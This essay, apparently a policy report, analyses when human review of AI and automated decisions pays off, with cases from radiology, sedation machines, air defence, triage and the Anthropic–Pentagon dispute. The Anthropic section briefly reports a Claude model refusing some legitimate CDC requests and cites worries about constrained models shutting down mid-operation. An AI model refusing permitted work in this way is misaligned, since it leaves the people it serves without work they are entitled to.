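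Professional identity also affects how doctors judge AI advice. Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave 265 doctors chest X-rays with advice written by human experts, but told some of them that an AI had produced it. Radiologists rated the same advice as worse when it carried the AI label, while doctors with less experience of X-rays did not. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had, so the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice did little to protect them from errors.

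Doctors may also worry about what colleagues think. In a 2025 experiment with 276 clinicians, Haiyang Yang and colleagues found that participants considered an imaginary doctor less skilled if the doctor relied on generative AI, though the penalty was smaller if the doctor used it only to check a decision. Ambitious young doctors might therefore avoid even accurate software, or use it without telling anyone.

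Training shapes what doctors see as their job. Radiologists who spend years learning to read scans will see it as reading scans, while trainees who have always worked with software may see it as supervising the software. Hospitals that want doctors to check software properly would have to teach and reward checking as a separate skill.

Hospitals also need staff to report errors. David Lyell and colleagues (2023) found 266 reports to the FDA of safety events involving machine-learning devices between 2015 and 2021. Most involved a problem with the device, but problems with how people used it were about four times as likely to cause harm. Whether staff report these mistakes depends on culture, because a nurse who expects blame has a good reason not to report pressing the wrong button. Without such reports, a hospital will underestimate how often its human checks fail.

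### Safety or self-interest?

A profession's objection to a machine that would take over its work may be both self-interested and correct. The history of Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients for colonoscopies, is an example. It gave propofol, a drug that can stop a patient breathing, and monitored the patient to adjust the dose. Press reports put its cost at about $150 per procedure, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthetist.

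American anaesthetists opposed Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine that sedated patients with propofol. The FDA refused approval in 2010, then granted it in 2013 on condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available, which removed part of the saving. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the machine in 2016 because few hospitals had bought it. The anaesthetists were protecting a source of income, but propofol is dangerous when given by untrained people. Sedasys could also give only lighter sedation than many doctors and patients were used to, so its poor sales don't prove that a profession blocked a better product.

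Asking what evidence would change the objector's mind can help separate the motives. A trial can test an anaesthetist's claim that one patient in a thousand will need rescue, but not the claim that only a doctor can care for a sedated patient. It also helps to ask whether the profession holds its own members to the standard it demands of the machine. Radiologists who want software to miss fewer than 1% of abnormal X-rays should be willing to let someone measure how many they miss themselves.

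### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, disagreed openly about how much human involvement there should be. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

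U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the positions of Anthropic and the defence department. Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law did not account for AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

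The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was more about who may set the limit than about any planned weapon.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Congress had written the first for cases where an adversary might sabotage a military system. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

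| | Designation under the 2010 sabotage law | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | Suspended the measures in March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
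| What followed | Observers expected the government to contest it | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the measures "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied partly on evidence that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it. Anthropic's restrictions exist only in a contract. She also noted that, the day after the designation, a senior official wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors as well, but stressed that the department may choose its own supplier.

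The appeals court in Washington was more willing to accept the department's judgement. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

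The evidence about access resolves the concern that Anthropic might sabotage a deployed model, but it doesn't fully resolve the concern that a model might refuse an instruction because of its training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the department tests each model before using it and could look for such refusals, as it would have to with any supplier's model.

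The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic under the second law, but the San Francisco ruling blocks the wider measures.

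### Supplier, army or legislature?

A supplier knows how its product fails, so it can reasonably refuse to sell it for tasks the product can't do. Makers of medical devices routinely limit what their products are for, and a regulator backs those limits. Anthropic's limits, however, applied only to Claude, and by Hegseth's account other companies were ready to supply the Pentagon without them. A supplier can therefore keep its own model out of a weapon without ensuring that a person stays in charge of the weapon.

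The government's supporters object that a private company has no right to that much influence. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may supply an essential system and keep control over lawful uses. This argument is strong against a company that wants to approve individual operations, but weaker against a restriction that both sides can read before they sign.

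It also doesn't justify penalties beyond losing the contract. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Engineers who fear such punishment may be slower to tell an army that their product isn't ready, even though the army needs that information more than the product.

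Armed forces know their operations best and are accountable for them, so they have to choose how much human involvement to require in each mission. But the United States has so little law on autonomous weapons that a limit of "any lawful use" lets the military write most of the rules for the weapons it wants to use.

Congress could set a limit that binds every supplier and commander. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. A separate bipartisan bill would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors but only voluntary guidance, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection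 in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the Senate's efforts but find important gaps in the protection of civilians.

If Congress required a person to authorise each lethal attack, the law would also resolve much of the contract dispute. A contract for "any lawful use" would then exclude fully autonomous killing, so the Pentagon could keep that wording and Anthropic would no longer need a separate clause on fully autonomous weapons.

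## How can one calculate whether a human check is worth having?

A hospital or army that is free to choose whether to have a human check can compare the harm the check prevents with the harm and expense it causes. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes this kind of comparison for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method weighs how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and the consequences of right and wrong decisions. The same reasoning applies to a person who checks a machine.

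A check does good when the reviewer corrects one of the machine's errors and does harm when the reviewer spoils a correct output. It also takes the reviewer's time and makes somebody wait. It is therefore worth having if the harm from the errors it corrects is greater than the harm from the outputs it spoils plus the cost of reviewing and waiting. Six quantities go into the calculation:

| Symbol | Meaning | How to estimate it |
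|---|---|---|
| *e* | The machine's error rate | Audit a random sample of its outputs |
| *c* | The reviewer's catch rate | Count how many of the machine's errors the reviewer corrects |
| *w* | The reviewer's wrongful override rate | Count how many correct outputs the reviewer spoils |
| *L* | The loss from one error | Put a value on the harm, in money, time or lives |
| *h* | The cost of one review | Multiply the reviewer's time by their pay |
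| *d* | The cost of the delay | Put a value on the harm done while a case waits |

The machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of those, so the check improves *ec* of all cases. The machine is right in the other 1 − *e*, and the reviewer spoils a share *w* of those. The check pays when

*L* × [*ec* − (1 − *e*)*w*] > *h* + *d*

If reviews cost nothing and cause no delay, a check is worth having only when the error rate *e* is above *w* ÷ (*c* + *w*), the point at which the two terms in the brackets balance. Below that rate it adds more errors than it removes, so it does net harm however serious the errors are.

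Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer catches half of the machine's errors and spoils 1% of its correct outputs. The break-even error rate is then 0.01 ÷ 0.51, or just under 2%.

| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected per 100 cases | Correct outputs spoiled per 100 cases | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.00 | 0.96 | 1.04 fewer errors |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 fewer errors |
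| 1% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 more errors |

A check is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it costs. If each review costs £5, including the cost of delay, a check at a 4% error rate is worthwhile only if the average error does more than about £480 of harm. At a 2.5% error rate, the threshold is about £1,800. At 1%, the check isn't worthwhile however much harm an error does, because it would add more errors than it removed.

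Real reviewers can be much worse than this one. The doctors in the dermatology trial described earlier caught 33.7% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrode 10.4% of its correct answers. At those rates, a check breaks even when the AI is wrong about 24% of the time, but this AI was wrong only 12.5% of the time.

For a perfect reviewer, *c* is 100% and *w* is zero, so the check is worth having whenever *e* is greater than (*h* + *d*) ÷ *L*. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind in which an AI reviewer checked another AI's drafts. A full check took nine lookups at 3 minutes each, or 27 minutes, and the loss from a missed error was 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking everything was therefore worthwhile above an error rate of 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. When the experimenters told the reviewer the true error rate, it almost always checked either everything or nothing, and it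 switched between the two near 4.5%. The result is not direct evidence about people, who rarely know the error rate and seldom do the calculation.

### When one kind of error is worse

The condition uses a single loss for every error, but a missed cancer usually does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study from environmental AI, instead assigns separate losses to misses and false alarms, and also counts the reviewer's mistakes.

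Weighing errors by how much harm they do can reverse the answer. Suppose 1% of the X-rays that software clears show a cancer it missed. For every 100 cleared scans, the reviewer from the example above would find 0.5 missed cancers and send 0.99 healthy patients for another scan. The check adds more errors than it removes, but it still does more good than harm if missing a cancer is more than twice as bad as rescanning a healthy patient. Most people would say it is much worse, so the hospital should keep the check if it can afford the reviewer's time.

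### Measuring the reviewer

Few organisations know their reviewers' catch rates. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a paper about software that reads invoices and bank statements, recommends recording whether the reviewer corrected a machine error, accepted one, changed a correct output, or passed the case to someone else. The first three counts give *c* and *w* if someone later establishes the right answer.

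Errors may be too rare to count this way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and test software, suggests planting known faults among the outputs and seeing how many the reviewer finds. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots an X-ray with the wrong patient's name may still miss a faint tumour. The paper also suggests having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

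The same paper proposes comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often the machine is wrong. A reviewer who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes is not checking its outputs. But a plausible override rate is weak evidence that the reviewer is helping. At a 4% error rate, the reviewer in the example overrides about 3 outputs in 100, and a third of those overrides are wrong. A reviewer who caught no errors and wrongly overrode 3% of the correct outputs would have almost the same override rate.

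### A person who only watches

A supervisor on the loop has to notice an error in time to act. If the chance of that is *p*, the supervisor catches *pc* of the machine's errors and spoils *pw* of its correct actions. The machine doesn't wait, so the cost of delay disappears, and supervision pays when

*pL* × [*ec* − (1 − *e*)*w*] > *h*

Here *h* is each case's share of the cost of the supervisor's shift. With *p* at 20% and a machine error rate of 4%, the supervisor removes about 0.2 errors per 100 cases, compared with 1.04 under approval. If watching costs £2 a case, the average error must cause more than £960 of harm to justify the supervision, twice as much as under approval at £5 a case.

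Using the same *p* for errors and for correct actions often overstates the supervisor's value, because a machine's error can look ordinary, as the Tornado did on the Patriot crew's display, and a correct action can look alarming. If the supervisor notices in time to stop 10% of the errors but 30% of the correct actions that they would wrongly reject, supervision adds about 0.1 errors per 100 cases.

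A human reviewer's chance of intervening in time may be close to zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing the time a competent reviewer needs with the time available. If the reviewer needs longer, the organisation should set limits on the machine beforehand instead of asking someone to approve each action.

### A missile defence example

For example, an air-defence battery might fire automatically or wait for an operator's approval. Waiting lets some missiles through, but the operator also recognises some friendly aircraft that the computer has misclassified as missiles. All the numbers in this example are invented.

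| | Automatic | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles stopped, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Friendly aircraft shot down, out of 100 tracked | 2 | 0.5 |

If 10 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft appear, requiring human approval prevents 1.5 wrongful shootdowns, but the delay lets 3 more missiles through. The check is worth having only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than twice as bad as letting a missile through.

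The answer depends heavily on what is in the sky:

| Missiles | Friendly aircraft | Extra missiles let through | Shootdowns prevented | How bad a shootdown must be for approval to pay, compared with a missile getting through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3 | 1.5 | More than 2 times as bad |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3 | 15 | More than one-fifth as bad |
| 100 | 100 | 30 | 1.5 | More than 20 times as bad |

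The same battery with the same crew should therefore probably wait for approval when friendly traffic is heavy and fire automatically during a mass attack. If a commander has to choose one setting for a whole war, it will be wrong in one of these situations.

The invented computer is much worse than the real Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties in 2003. Requiring human approval could have prevented at most those two shootdowns. If it had also let through three of the nine Iraqi missiles, it would have been worthwhile only if shooting down a friendly aircraft was more than one and a half times as bad as letting a missile through.

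### Letting the machine pass on uncertain cases

Reviewers also have limited time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that when outputs need more review time than an organisation has, either some go unreviewed or each gets less attention, and more errors get through. A doctor with eight hours can give 120 cases four minutes each. Suppose 240 cases arrive, the machine's error rate is 4%, and halving the time per case would halve the catch rate to 25% without changing the wrongful override rate. Giving all 240 cases two minutes each would remove only 0.04 errors per 100 cases, while giving 120 of them four minutes each and leaving the rest unreviewed would remove 0.52.

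The doctor can do better still by choosing the right 120 cases to review. Many programs give each output a confidence score. If the score is calibrated, about 90% of the outputs with a score of 90% are correct. A deferral rule can sort the cases by that score. In the illustrative table below, a machine makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases, and the reviewer again has a catch rate of 50% and a wrongful override rate of 1%.

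| Machine's confidence | Cases | Machine's errors | Effect of checking them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 4 | 6.0 more errors |
| Medium | 150 | 6 | 1.6 fewer errors |
| Low | 50 | 20 | 9.7 fewer errors |

Checking all 1,000 cases would leave about 25 errors. Checking only the 200 with medium or low confidence would leave about 19 and take a fifth of the work. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too.

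The right confidence threshold for review varies by task. Under Lonkar's rule, a review is worth its cost when the chance that the output is correct is below 1 − *r* − (*h* ÷ *L*), where *r* is the error rate that remains after review, *h* is the cost of a review and *L* is the cost of an error. If a review costs £2 and leaves 2% of cases wrong, the threshold is 96% for errors that cost £100 and 88% for errors that cost £20.

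A score measures how reliable the machine is, but not whether a person would do better. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that even calibrated predictions aren't enough, in general, to work out where the person or the machine is more accurate. A designer also needs past cases that both of them assessed and where the correct answer later became known.

### CoDoC and its successors

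Google researchers used this kind of record to build CoDoC, a deferral system. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that CoDoC learns from three facts about each past case: the diagnostic AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease. It then estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more often right at each score. Typically the AI decides when the score is close to 0 or 1, and a clinician decides the cases in between without the AI's help.

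In the study's preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) tested CoDoC on the mammograms of 25,856 British women. Compared with the usual two readers, CoDoC found at least as many cancers, cut callbacks from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The paper reports a 25% fall in false alarms, but the rise in specificity it reports, from 96.1% to 96.9%, implies a fall of about 20%.

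The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial programs that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using patients from Bangladesh. It improved three of them but not the two most accurate. To find out whether a better rule would have helped those two, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases themselves, and let it use up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then it did hardly better than the AI alone. Radiologists may well have been right about some patients whom these programs got wrong, but CoDoC could not identify those patients from the scores.

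CoDoC's results came entirely from old records, in which clinicians had read the images in the ordinary way. Clinicians may perform differently when they know that a machine has passed them only the cases it was uncertain about. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model at all.

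In a Dutch study, Sarah Verboom and colleagues added a separate measure of uncertainty to an AI's estimate of the probability of cancer, because they had found that the estimate is not always a good guide to the AI's reliability. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), they set the thresholds on half of 41,469 past mammograms and tested them on the other half. The AI alone decided 38% of the cases, and two radiologists read the rest. Screening found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 cases, compared with 6.7 under the normal procedure, and the share of women called back hardly changed. The AI wrongly cleared one woman whose cancer the radiologists had found. It would also have made 19% of the decisions to call women back, and Verboom thinks women may prefer a radiologist to review those.

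Other confidence scores are close to useless. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on whether brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and recorded each model's stated confidence. On scans from people treated for brain tumours, no confidence threshold kept any model's error rate on accepted answers to 5%, even when the threshold was chosen with hindsight. MedGemma-4B's stated confidence averaged 95%, but it missed more than half of the abnormal scans. InternVL2.5-8B also missed more than half of them, yet on healthy volunteers it would have met the 5% limit without deferring any scans. A hospital that tested its deferral rule mainly on healthy people could therefore choose a model because it rarely reports tumours.

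The case for deferral also changes as machines improve. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had members of the public judge whether statements were true, with or without an estimate from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people alone otherwise | 74.7% |
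| The AI when confident, people with its estimate otherwise | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than having a person decide all of them. Showing people the AI's estimate for the cases they kept added almost nothing.

In an August 2026 version of the paper, the economists recalculated the best division for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with web access. They assumed that people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. The share of statements that should go to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the benefit of involving them fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people made every decision with Sol's help, accuracy would be 83.0%, compared with 86.4% for Sol alone. An organisation that calculated the value of its human check in 2024 should therefore recalculate it.

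### Auditing what the machine decides alone

An organisation that stops checking some cases stops learning how often the machine gets them wrong. Nash and colleagues propose rereading a random sample of cleared X-rays. They doubt that hospitals could rely on reports of harm instead, because staff report few problems with medical devices. They also warn that software can become less accurate when the patients, scanners or diagnostic criteria change, so one audit at the start is not enough.

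By the rule of thumb used earlier, an auditor who finds no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. If the true rate were *e*, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is about 5% at *e* = 3/*n* and less at higher rates. One error in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

The number of cases an audit needs depends on what the organisation wants to prove. Showing that the error rate is below the 2% break-even point in the first example takes about 150 cases without an error. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 such cases, by Lonkar's calculation.

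Small audits can easily make software look safer than it is. In the earlier example of a hospital taking 1,000 chest X-rays, the software cleared 469 normal scans and, by mistake, 3 abnormal ones. A radiologist who reread 47 of the cleared scans would have about a three in four chance of finding none of the mistakes. At 47 rereads per 1,000 X-rays, the hospital would have to take roughly 64,000 X-rays to audit 3,000 cleared scans.

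The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the auditor never misses an error and that the cases are independent. If the auditor catches only half of the errors, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If all the audited scans come from one machine in one week, they provide little evidence about the hospital's other machines.

Auditors should also review cases that software has not flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in the main American food aid programme. When the software flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it when ordinary reviews of other cases were added. Even if the software flagged every error it could detect, only a person looking at unflagged cases could find the types it can't detect.

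### Where the calculation fails

Shared errors are a common reason for overestimating a check. A radiologist who catches 80% of all tumours may catch only 20% of the ones the software misses. With a wrongful override rate of 1%, that difference raises the break-even point from 1.2% to 4.8%. The catch rate therefore has to be measured on cases the machine gets wrong. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) find that the overlap between what a person and an AI know helps determine whether working together improves or harms their decisions, because people tend to ignore that overlap, as the radiologists did in the earlier chest X-ray experiment.

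The quantities can also change together. Suppose an update cuts the machine's error rate from 4% to 2.5%. That is still above the 2% break-even point, so the check seems worth keeping. But if reviewers pay less attention to the better machine and their catch rate falls from 50% to 30%, the break-even point rises to 3.2% and the check does more harm than good. Nobody would notice this from the old figures. New equipment, new patients or a new kind of aircraft can change the machine's error rate just as quickly.

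An adversary makes past averages even less reliable. An enemy who learns that a system attacks certain shapes without human approval can put those shapes where attacking them will do the most damage. Deferring only uncertain cases to people makes this worse, because the most useful decoy is then one that the software misclassifies with high confidence, which no person reviews. The enemy can also send so many ambiguous targets that the reviewers run out of time. An army can have people check a random sample of high-confidence cases, which the enemy can't predict, but it can't calculate how many to check from last year's error rate.

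The last difficulty is judging how bad each kind of error is. A wasted hour is easy to price, but a commander can't calculate how many missiles hitting a base are as bad as one airliner shot down. Officers, airline passengers and people living near the base would probably give different answers. An analyst can still work out the ratio at which the decision changes, which is two to one in the missile example. If everyone concerned thinks a wrongful shootdown is at least five times as bad as a missile hitting the base, they can agree to require approval without agreeing on an exact number. If some put the ratio above two and others below it, they will know what they disagree about, but they can't settle it by calculation.

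## How should the criteria be weighed when they disagree?

A calculation may favour removing a human check that the law requires, patients want and doctors regard as their job. This is nearly the case for chest X-rays in Britain, where software could clear many of the normal ones, but the law requires a trained person to evaluate each image and few patients want a machine to work alone. A hospital or army in this position needs a way to weigh the conflicting criteria.

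### Limits, trade-offs or staged withdrawal

An organisation can treat some criteria as limits and choose the best arrangement within them. A hospital might rule out anything unlawful, or anything that makes a minority of patients worse off, and then pick the cheapest arrangement that remains. The best argument for limits is that they stop small concessions from adding up. A manager who is short of money, or an officer under attack, can always find a reason to give up a little more human control.

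Engineers can also build limits into a machine. Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, describe ATRACT, a British project developing a drone to help medics find and sort wounded soldiers. They recommend fixed rules for physical safety and compliance with the Geneva Conventions, and adaptive software for choices such as the route.

Limits usually fail because they are drawn in the wrong place. No benefit can justify crossing a limit, so a badly drawn one can lead to many deaths for little gain. Too many limits are also a problem. If an arrangement can be ruled out on grounds of law, ethics, doctrine or cultural habit alone, there may be none left, and the patient goes on waiting. Law has to be a limit for anyone it binds. The case for treating doctrine and cultural habit as limits is weaker, because an organisation can rewrite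 its own doctrine, and a habit needs some reason behind it.

The alternative is to give every criterion a weight and add up the scores. Resources are finite, so every choice involves a tradeoff between safety and other goals, even if nobody states it. Writing the weights down at least lets people dispute them. But a high score on one criterion can hide an unacceptable score on another in the total.

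A contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, shows how this can happen. Teams built robots and drones to find and assess casualties, and in the last exercise their machines worked alongside medics. According to DARPA's *systems competition* page, 20% of the score depended on the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated before they notionally died. A team got 15 bonus points if its machines ran autonomously at least 60% of the time.

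Suppose the score is out of 100 and two teams do equally well on everything else. One treats 90% of the severely injured, which earns it 18 points, but it runs its machines autonomously only half the time and misses the 15-point autonomy bonus. The other treats 20%, which earns it 4 points, but it gets the bonus and wins by one point. This scoring is defensible in a contest meant to encourage autonomy, but it would be a terrible way to choose equipment for an army.

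Staged withdrawal starts with a person approving every decision and reduces human review as evidence accumulates, as in Utah's prescription pilots. People who disagree about how to weigh the criteria can still agree on what evidence would justify the next step. The approval stage also produces that evidence, because a person and a machine judge the same cases.

The typical mistake is to treat agreement as accuracy. If reviewers approve outputs without checking them, the machine will seem to match their judgement almost perfectly and will move on to the next stage. Abulibdeh and colleagues object that human review is often symbolic, and this undermines review as a source of evidence about the machine as well as a safeguard. Reviewers avoid this problem if they record their own judgement before seeing the machine's output.

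Evidence from one setting may also not hold in another. In DARPA's 2025 round, a team called DART had the highest score, 536 points, after a simulated attack on a transport aircraft. It scored 192 and came fourth after a simulated night ambush. An army that had tested DART's machines only on the aircraft attack might have withdrawn its reviewers too early.

Staged withdrawal has a drawback even when it works. If the machine is already better than the person, patients are worse off until the approval stage ends. A gun like Phalanx has only seconds to stop a missile, so it can hardly begin with human approval in combat.

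### Can medicine learn from the military debate?

James Hillis, a neurologist, and Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, think medicine can borrow from the argument over weapons. Hillis and Payne (2024), in *Health AI needs meaningful human involvement*, start from a conflict between scale and oversight: software can handle far more cases than people can check. They argue that the key to effective AI is "meaningful human involvement", and that both fields have to decide when, how and by whom decisions should be made. They list three considerations that medicine and war share:

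- how much risk to life is acceptable
- who is responsible and accountable
- how much autonomy to give to the machine

They accept that the goals of combat and healthcare differ sharply. These are the right questions for both fields, but medicine can't take its answer from the military debate, which hasn't produced an agreed one. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed the medical literature and found no robust concept of meaningful human control there either. They suggest dividing the concept into enabling, exercising and evaluating control.

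How far the parallel holds depends on five differences between the fields.

In war, enemies try to fool software, which favours keeping a person involved in identifying targets. They also jam radio links and fire fast missiles, which favours automating the response.

Hospitals can offer a doctor to patients who object to software, but armies don't ask the people who live near a target for their consent. An army therefore needs a stronger justification for exposing them to additional risk, so it should keep a person involved wherever that lowers the risk.

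Armies can't run anything like Sweden's MASAI trial, so they will rarely have such good evidence for removing a person. This favours keeping the person, though less strongly than it seems, because armies also lack good evidence that the person helps.

An army is less likely than a hospital to discover its errors. Automated systems can repeat an unnoticed error many times, so poor feedback is a reason to keep people involved and withdraw them more slowly.

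Armies fear falling behind rivals that could attack them, which pushes them towards less human involvement. A hospital that automates late may have longer queues than its neighbour, but it doesn't face that threat. Ukraine's defence AI chief predicted that whichever system has more data and understands it better "will gain the advantage over the other" (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). Competition is a good reason to automate where speed decides the outcome, but it doesn't make a machine any more accurate.

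Differences in consent, trials and feedback give armies more reason than hospitals to keep people involved, but rivalry gives armies more reason to remove them. Armies could also learn from medicine. Randomised trials, independent regulators and public reports of errors are common there, and armies have few equivalents.

### Changing the level of control during a task

The arrangements compared so far are fixed, but the right amount of human involvement can change within minutes. In a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a book for defence policymakers in NATO countries, Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez say that the right amount for aircraft navigation depends mainly on how much time is left.

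In their example, a remotely piloted aircraft may be on course to hit another. While the two are far apart, predictions are uncertain and false alarms are common. Software shows the pilot which manoeuvres would lead to a conflict, and the pilot chooses one that wouldn't, or waits for more information. If a collision is less than a minute away, the software manoeuvres the aircraft itself, because the pilot may react too late or the radio link may have failed. American F-16 fighters already have a system that overrides the pilot to stop the aircraft hitting the ground, and its first officially reported save was in November 2014.

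Theunissen and Suarez also show that automatic landing equipment has to be ten times more reliable if the pilot has no veto. The safety target they cite is one catastrophic accident in a billion landings. In the safety analysis, a pilot who looks for the runway at 100 feet and can abort is assumed to cut the risk by a factor of ten, so the equipment alone may fail once in 100 million landings.

The factor of ten is only as reliable as the evidence for it. An organisation that assumed the same benefit from a doctor or an air-defence crew would often be wrong, because a reviewer who catches a third of the machine's errors reduces the number of errors by a factor of 1.5 at most.

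Theunissen and Suarez suggest that designers of automatic landing systems consider locking the pilot out near the end of a landing, once a mistaken intervention is more likely to cause an accident than letting the machine continue. They otherwise favour keeping a person involved, partly because people handled unexpected situations better than the AI of the time. That comparison is about ten years old and needs repeating with current systems, but the argument for a late lockout doesn't depend on it.

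Methnani and colleagues want automated systems in general to allow such changes, a feature they call variable autonomy. The designer has to decide which functions can pass between person and machine, who can transfer them, and what triggers the transfer. In some designs only the person can take or give up control, while in others the machine can also do so, for example when the person doesn't respond or is under extreme stress.

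Handing control back to a person is the hard part, because it usually happens when the situation has become confusing, and the person may have been doing something else. Methnani and colleagues say that this person must be capable, available and authorised to decide, and that a response isn't guaranteed. The system therefore needs a safe default while it waits. An insulin pump that loses its sensor can return to a dose that a doctor set beforehand, and a drone can circle. An air-defence battery has no safe default, since both firing and holding fire may kill somebody.

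Letting the machine judge when a person is too stressed to stay in control is also risky. The crew of the Vincennes was under extreme stress, but Aegis had not identified the airliner either, so handing control to the system would not necessarily have saved the plane.

### Sorting the wounded on a battlefield

Triage means deciding which casualties to treat first when there are too few people to treat everyone. Drones and software that help with triage belong to both medicine and war. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage* (2025) describes a system built for the DARPA contest. Drones find the casualties, and ground robots measure their vital signs, look for injuries and test their alertness. The system then grades each casualty's injuries for the responders.

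The contest's final simulated a tornado at an outdoor market with 54 casualties, some trapped in collapsed buildings. Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that a University of Maryland team won with drones and three four-legged robots.

**Cost** favours automation. Medics are scarce. One who needs two minutes to reach and assess each casualty will take 24 minutes to get through twelve, and a person with a severed artery can bleed to death within a few minutes. Attack drones have made the delays much worse. *Ukraine's Medical Evacuations Go Airborne* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers have lost limbs while trapped at the front. A triage drone could also spare medics from crossing open ground to reach somebody who is already dead.

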